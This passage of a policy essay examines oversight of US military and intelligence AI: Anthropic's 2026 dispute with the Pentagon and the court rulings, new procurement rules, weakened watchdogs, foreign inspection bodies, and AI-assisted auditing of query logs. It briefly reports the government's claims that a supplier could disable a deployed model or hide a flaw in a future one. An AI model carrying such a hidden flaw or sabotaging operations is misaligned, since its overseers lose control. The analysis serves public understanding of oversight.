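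If judges applied the ruling to intelligence agencies, running a model over millions of Americans' location records might require a warrant. But the Court was discussing police who demanded records from a company, and an agency that buys similar data from a broker could argue that it demanded nothing. The robber, Okello Chatrie, could also raise the issue only because the police found him through the records and had to defend the search in court. A person whom a model picked out for closer attention but who was never charged would have the same right, but no criminal case in which to raise it.

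### Anthropic's two conditions

Suppliers know which agency bought their model and on what terms, and a supplier that loses its contracts can easily show a court that it was harmed. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the company's terms of service an unplanned check on the military.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits depended on the contract alone, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the terms technically.

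In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

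Amodei's point about surveillance explains why the word "lawful" mattered so much. If the law already banned everything Anthropic meant by mass surveillance, the department would have lost nothing by keeping the restriction. It could only affect legal surveillance that Anthropic still refused to support, such as, perhaps, using a model to assemble profiles of Americans from data that agencies can buy.

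On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, since a company dangerous enough to exclude would not normally be essential to defence. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

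### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. One law, section 3252 of title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage by "any person", and challenges to designations under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

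On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation and on the orders of 27 February. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no notice or chance to respond. The whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk.

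Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden flaw. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

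The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that omitted this explanation, and Congress did not ask for it. The requirement was unclassified and clearly listed what he had to report, yet the omission became public only because the company sued.

Lin accepted that the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But she thought barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, went far beyond a customer's choice. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they had also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. The government's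 counsel would not answer yes or no when asked whether it could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

Her ruling leaves the department free to buy from someone else, and she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling protects a company that argues in public for limits on military AI, but the department doesn't have to accept those limits.

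The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the other designation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a product could simply stop buying it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The department instead reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

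On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On free speech, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech".

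The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" may explain part of the courts' disagreement, but not the part about free speech, where they interpreted much the same events in opposite ways. Lin relied on Michael's wording, which gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s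 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The government's remaining theory assumes that a supplier could hide a flaw in a new model and that the department's tests might miss it. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If the tests are that weak, the department needs better tests for every supplier's model, and removing the supplier that complained in public does little to reduce the risk from the others.

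### New rules for suppliers

While the D.C. Circuit was considering its decision, the president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, turned the department's position into policy for all security agencies. According to the software reseller Carahsoft's summary, these agencies must guarantee, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is easy to defend, because a company should not be able to switch off a unit's software in combat. The evidence in the California case indicated that Claude already met this standard.

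The memorandum also orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, written for clients of the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm adds that the order applies to companies showing a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. The government normally pays for the work done so far when it ends a contract for convenience, but when it ends one for default, it treats the company as having broken the contract and may demand money back.

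A supplier that fights a default termination over secret work can face the same state secrets privilege as the widows in *Reynolds*. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but no court could examine that claim without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court let the contractors keep the money they had received but did not let them claim more. An AI company that accused an agency of misusing its model on a classified network might never get a ruling on whether it was right.

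EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that private companies should not decide military policy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company could later use the same leverage for a worse reason, such as commercial advantage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to the uncertainty that commanders face when an essential supplier reserves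 control over lawful uses.

Michael's testimony gave that worry some support. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, it would be absurd for a general to have to wait for a company to answer the phone, and a fixed rule that both sides knew in advance would be much easier to defend.

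The argument for suppliers' limits is that nobody else had set similar ones. The Pentagon can waive its own directive on autonomous weapons, and President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum whose framework had banned certain uses of AI. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons were not law. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes protect Americans from some kinds of monitoring, but Congress wrote most of those statutes before AI models could process millions of messages. For several months, Anthropic's terms were among the few specific limits that the Pentagon could not change on its own.

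Suppliers' contract limits were still a weak check, because the Pentagon needs only one capable company to agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If five companies can each do the job and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all five refuse is only 17%. A company that expects a rival to agree also has less reason to refuse.

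Suppliers can also act as fire alarms, outsiders whose complaints alert Congress to a problem. An Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as evidence of hostility. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After this episode, most suppliers will probably prefer to keep quiet.

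Congress could move the two limits from contracts into law. That would answer the objection about unelected executives and apply the limits to every supplier's models and any the military builds itself. Anthropic could not check whether the department was following its terms, so a law would also have to give someone the right to inspect the prompts.

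## Inspectors and testers with access to the systems

American security agencies already have inspectors and testers who could, in principle, read prompts and logs, but many of them work from documents and interviews. Since 2025, several of their offices have lost staff or members.

An overseer that relies on an agency's reports learns only what the agency has noticed and chosen to disclose. For more than two years the NSA misdescribed its alert list to the surveillance court, and a single search of the list would have revealed the mistake. Direct access to the system lets an overseer run that search, but only if it has someone who knows what to look for.

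### The Pentagon's own checks

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". A division of its AI office runs the programme, and a 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises a GAO report of 14 October. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more people while the office was being restructured.

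The programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that during those months they had problems the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both.

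Even with ten people, the division would not have been an independent check, because its job, as officials described it to GAO, was to speed up adoption by building trust in AI. In August 2025 the deputy defense secretary transferred the whole AI office, which had reported to him, to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is one of GenAI.mil's main promoters. The move was meant to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

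GAO's evidence came largely from what officials told it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses that the Defense Department had reported by February 2026, and the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment. These admissions are useful, but ten uses are too few to represent all 378, and officials may not know about faults that a test would find. The audit also took two years, and GenAI.mil did not exist when it began.

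The Pentagon's inspector general had planned to evaluate AI products as well as policy. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) explains that the evaluators dropped the products because the policy was unfinished. A directive due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later. They left the products for a possible future evaluation.

### The weapons testers

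The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

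In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". That November he said the department would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in combat. The argument is reasonable in principle, since soldiers can also die because a weapon arrives late. But according to a letter from several lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), by May 2026 the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts and had missed a deadline for reporting on their effects.

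The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, a little over a third of 126. The unit figures for May 2025 in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89, so by that count about half the posts are back. The 126 may include posts in units that Hegseth's order abolished. The cyber team had regained nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare team had regained only five of 19.

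The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new technology, and its staff worried that the armed services would use that route to avoid tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this.

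The testers also lost access to their own test data for about two months when the department's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which kept the data, stopped (GAO). They lost some of their secure workspace too. Outsiders later lost access to the office's unclassified annual reports, all of which had been removed from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter.

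### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice. She did not reinstate them, because he could have dismissed them again after waiting 30 days.

The offices carried on under acting heads, and at least one still investigated the head of its own department. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspectorate reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined to be interviewed, and his phone held only some of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on those published by The Atlantic magazine. The magazine had them because an official had added one of its journalists to the chat by mistake. Without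 that mistake, the investigators would have had much less evidence.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which assessed the bulk phone-records programme in 2014, is in worse shape. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue approved ones (The Record). It therefore cannot start an inquiry into, for example, how intelligence agencies use language models to search intercepted messages.

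Judge Reggie Walton, who had handled the phone-records violations in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) did not accept that losing a quorum would stop the board doing its job, and the members did not return. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents may freely dismiss members of independent agencies (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). The board's case was still open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for keeping it separate. A few days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered removals at two small boards, probably including this one (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

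The board still publishes reports, including a staff report of 2 April 2026 on Section 702, which concluded that recent reforms were working and that the agencies had followed the targeting rules more than 99.8% of the time (MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026)). If that rate applied to each of the nearly 300,000 foreign targets, there could be up to 600 mistakes. The rate does not cover searches for Americans. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that officials were presenting one member's work as the board's. A spokesperson replied that the board had adopted rules for such staff reports in October 2024, while it still had a quorum (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

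In 2025, the FBI closed the internal office that looked for misuse of surveillance. The Justice Department still has reviewers, but they work for the same administration as the FBI.

### Inspectors who can log in

Several other democracies have given overseers stronger rights to examine intelligence systems. The table compares five bodies.

| Body | Powers | Technical expertise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
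| TIB, Netherlands | Can block intrusive surveillance before it starts | Three members, two of them experienced judges and usually one technologist | Judges a written request and does not watch the operation |
| CTIVD, Netherlands | Searches the services' systems itself | IT specialists on its staff | Most of its findings are advisory |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Britain | Judges approve warrants, and inspectors can demand access to systems | A Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts | The panel advises but does not inspect |
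| Independent Control Council, Germany | Approves the foreign intelligence service's bulk surveillance and inspects it later | Technical staff in its administrative arm | Covers one service, and only computer systems that the service alone controls |
| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), Canada | Reviews any federal national security work after the event | Its own technology staff | Cannot see cabinet confidences or enforce its recommendations |

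The Dutch case shows how much binding power matters even when inspectors have access. In 2020 the CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, used its access to examine large datasets that the services had obtained by hacking, most of them about people of no intelligence interest. The law set a time limit for deciding what was relevant, and the CTIVD found that the services had kept whole datasets past it by declaring everything in them relevant. Ministers disagreed and issued a rule that let the services go on using such data. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained to the CTIVD's complaints division, which can issue binding decisions. In June 2022 the division ordered the services to delete five datasets.

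Also in 2022, the CTIVD reported on commercial tools that automatically search the open internet and many other sources. Some offered data that hackers had stolen or companies had leaked. The inspectors concluded that the services' general power to consult open sources did not provide enough protection for searches on this scale. They could not have learned this from a licence agreement and had to examine what the tools returned.

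The TIB has influenced automated analysis by refusing requests to collect the data for it. In its early years it turned down requests to tap internet cables in bulk because the services had not shown that the collection would be targeted enough. The services complained, fairly, that they could not fully describe a cable's traffic before examining it. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 replaced some of the TIB's advance checks on cyber operations with checks by the CTIVD while operations are under way, and gave the CTIVD power to stop them. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan for this law. The TIB has only one technologist among its three members, so a single resignation can remove most of its technical judgement.

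Britain's experience shows that a right of access does not guarantee that inspectors will find problems. British law lets the commissioner's office demand access to any "apparatus, systems or other facilities" it needs. Yet a tribunal found in 2023 that, from late 2014, MI5, the domestic security service, had seriously breached the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. Inspections had not uncovered the problem, and the commissioner learned of it only when MI5 told him in February 2019. His inspectors then examined the systems closely. For automated analysis, the commissioner's office commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI. The study, published in 2023, proposed questions to ask before approving a tool, including what data it uses and how much of its output a person inspects.

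Germany's council exists because the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules on the foreign intelligence service's bulk surveillance in 2020 and told parliament to create an independent body to oversee it. The judges added that the law might have to regulate algorithms so that overseers could follow how they work. This goes further than any American ruling on intelligence software. The council started work in 2022, and the public has learned little about how it examines individual systems. Its access is limited to systems that the service alone controls, which is a serious gap because intelligence services share many tools and databases with foreign partners.

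The clearest example of an inspector informing a court about automated analysis is from Canada. In 2006 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service opened a data analysis centre and began keeping data about people who were not under suspicion, collected under warrants aimed at others. The Federal Court, which issued the warrants, learned of the centre only about ten years later, from a public report by the committee that preceded NSIRA. In 2016 Justice Simon Noël ruled that keeping the data was illegal.

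NSIRA, which replaced the committee in 2019, has since examined how the border agency screens air passengers. The agency's software compares travellers' details with "scenarios", combinations of characteristics that officials associate with a threat. In 2022 NSIRA found that the agency could not always justify the characteristics it used and so risked discriminating against some travellers. But NSIRA's access varies by agency. In its early reports it complained that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's equivalent of the NSA, would not let it search the Establishment's files directly. The Establishment's staff ran the searches instead.

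### How software checks a query log

A query log is a database's record of who searched it and for what. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data make a good example, because the law now requires prior approval for most of them. An automated check would work like this:

1. The system records each search with the employee's name, the time, the search term, whether the term belongs to an American, the written reason, and the name of whoever approved it.
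2. It immediately sends a copy to a store that the agency's own administrators cannot edit.
3. Software tests each record. Some rules are exact, such as whether the approval came before the search and whether the case number belongs to an open case. Others look for unusual patterns, such as 50 searches in an hour or a search for a colleague or a member of Congress.
4. The software puts the records that fail into a queue, the most serious first, and notes which rule each one broke.
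5. An investigator outside the employee's chain of command reads the reason, questions the employee and decides whether the search was proper.
6. The investigator reports violations to the court and Congress, and the agency deletes what the search produced.

Audits of access records can catch misuse quickly. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused signals intelligence. In one, a member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. But another employee monitored foreign women's phones from 1998 to 2003, and the agency learned of it only after one of the women told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls.

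The log can be incomplete before anyone tests it. The FBI had a filter that let staff select a person's messages without recording a query, which would have defeated every later step. Administrators may also be able to bypass the log. After Edward Snowden left with thousands of documents, the NSA could not establish exactly what he had taken.

A rule can also be wrong. If the NSA's lawyers had written the test for the alert list in 2006, it would have exempted data that was not yet "archived" and found no violations. Overseers therefore need to write the rules themselves, or at least check them. An employee who knows the test can also type a false reason that passes it.

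AI creates a newer problem for audit logs. An analyst may ask a model one question, and the model may run 200 searches and return a paragraph. A log of only the question omits almost everything that happened, while a log of all 200 searches makes the model's choices look like the analyst's. The system would have to record and link the prompt, each search, the documents the model opened, and the answer.

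### Where AI would help an overseer

The FBI made 7,413 searches for information about Americans in 2025. At ten minutes each, one investigator could review them all in about seven months without AI. In 2021 the total was about 3 million, which would have taken 250 people a year.

Suppose that 1% of those 3 million searches were improper, and that a model caught 90% of the improper ones but wrongly flagged 2% of the proper ones. It would flag 86,400 searches, of which 27,000, or 31%, would be real violations. Seven people could review all 86,400 in a year. If only one search in 10,000 were improper, the same model would flag about 60,000 searches to find 270 violations, and a tired investigator would probably start dismissing flags without reading them. Exact rules, such as a missing approval, produce far fewer false alarms and should run first. A language model is more useful for judging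 whether a written reason supports the search.

No intelligence overseer appears to have published the results of using AI this way. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, which have a similar problem with staff who look up neighbours and celebrities. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, computer scientists then at the University of Michigan, developed software that looks for an innocent explanation each time someone opens a patient's record, such as an appointment with that doctor. It could explain more than 94% of the accesses in the university hospital's data, which would still leave up to 60,000 unexplained out of every million. Intelligence work also offers fewer innocent explanations that a computer can look up, because analysts follow hunches and have no equivalent of a medical appointment.

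Under its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO plans to use AI in its own audits, with people making the critical decisions and continuous monitoring of the tools. GAO's experience would help other overseers most if it published error rates, but its results may not carry over to them because it has limited access to intelligence records.

An overseer could measure a model's errors itself by planting fake violations in the log without telling the agency and counting how many the model catches. It should also read a random sample of the searches that the model cleared. If all 400 searches in a sample were proper, the true share of violations among cleared searches would very likely be below 0.75%. With about 2.9 million cleared searches, that could still mean up to 22,000 missed violations, so the sample would have to be much larger to be reassuring.

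Computing would be the easiest requirement to meet. A year's log of three million entries, at two kilobytes each, takes up six gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If each entry came to 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a server handling 5,000 tokens a second would read the log in three and a half days. A small open model would be enough, preferably not the one the agency uses. Checking a targeting system would be much more expensive, because inspectors would have to rerun its model on scarce chips on a classified network.

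Access and clearances are harder to get. A list of everyone an intelligence service has searched for is one of its greatest secrets, and a second copy gives foreign spies another target. Overseers could reduce that risk by replacing names with codes until a search is flagged, though a coded log would hide some patterns, such as an employee looking up a relative. Two or three engineers would still need clearances for every programme that feeds the log, and the overseer would need its own secure room and machines. Agencies also worry, with reason, that analysts who expect an investigator's call will avoid searches they ought to make. Investigators could ease this worry by responding to honest mistakes with training and punishing only deliberate misuse.

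In the United States, the surveillance court may be the best place to start. It can already appoint outside technologists, and agencies must already report violations to it. Its judges are replaced slowly, and the president cannot dismiss them. If Congress restores Section 702, it could require the FBI and the NSA to send the court their query logs every day, and pay for the few people needed to read them.
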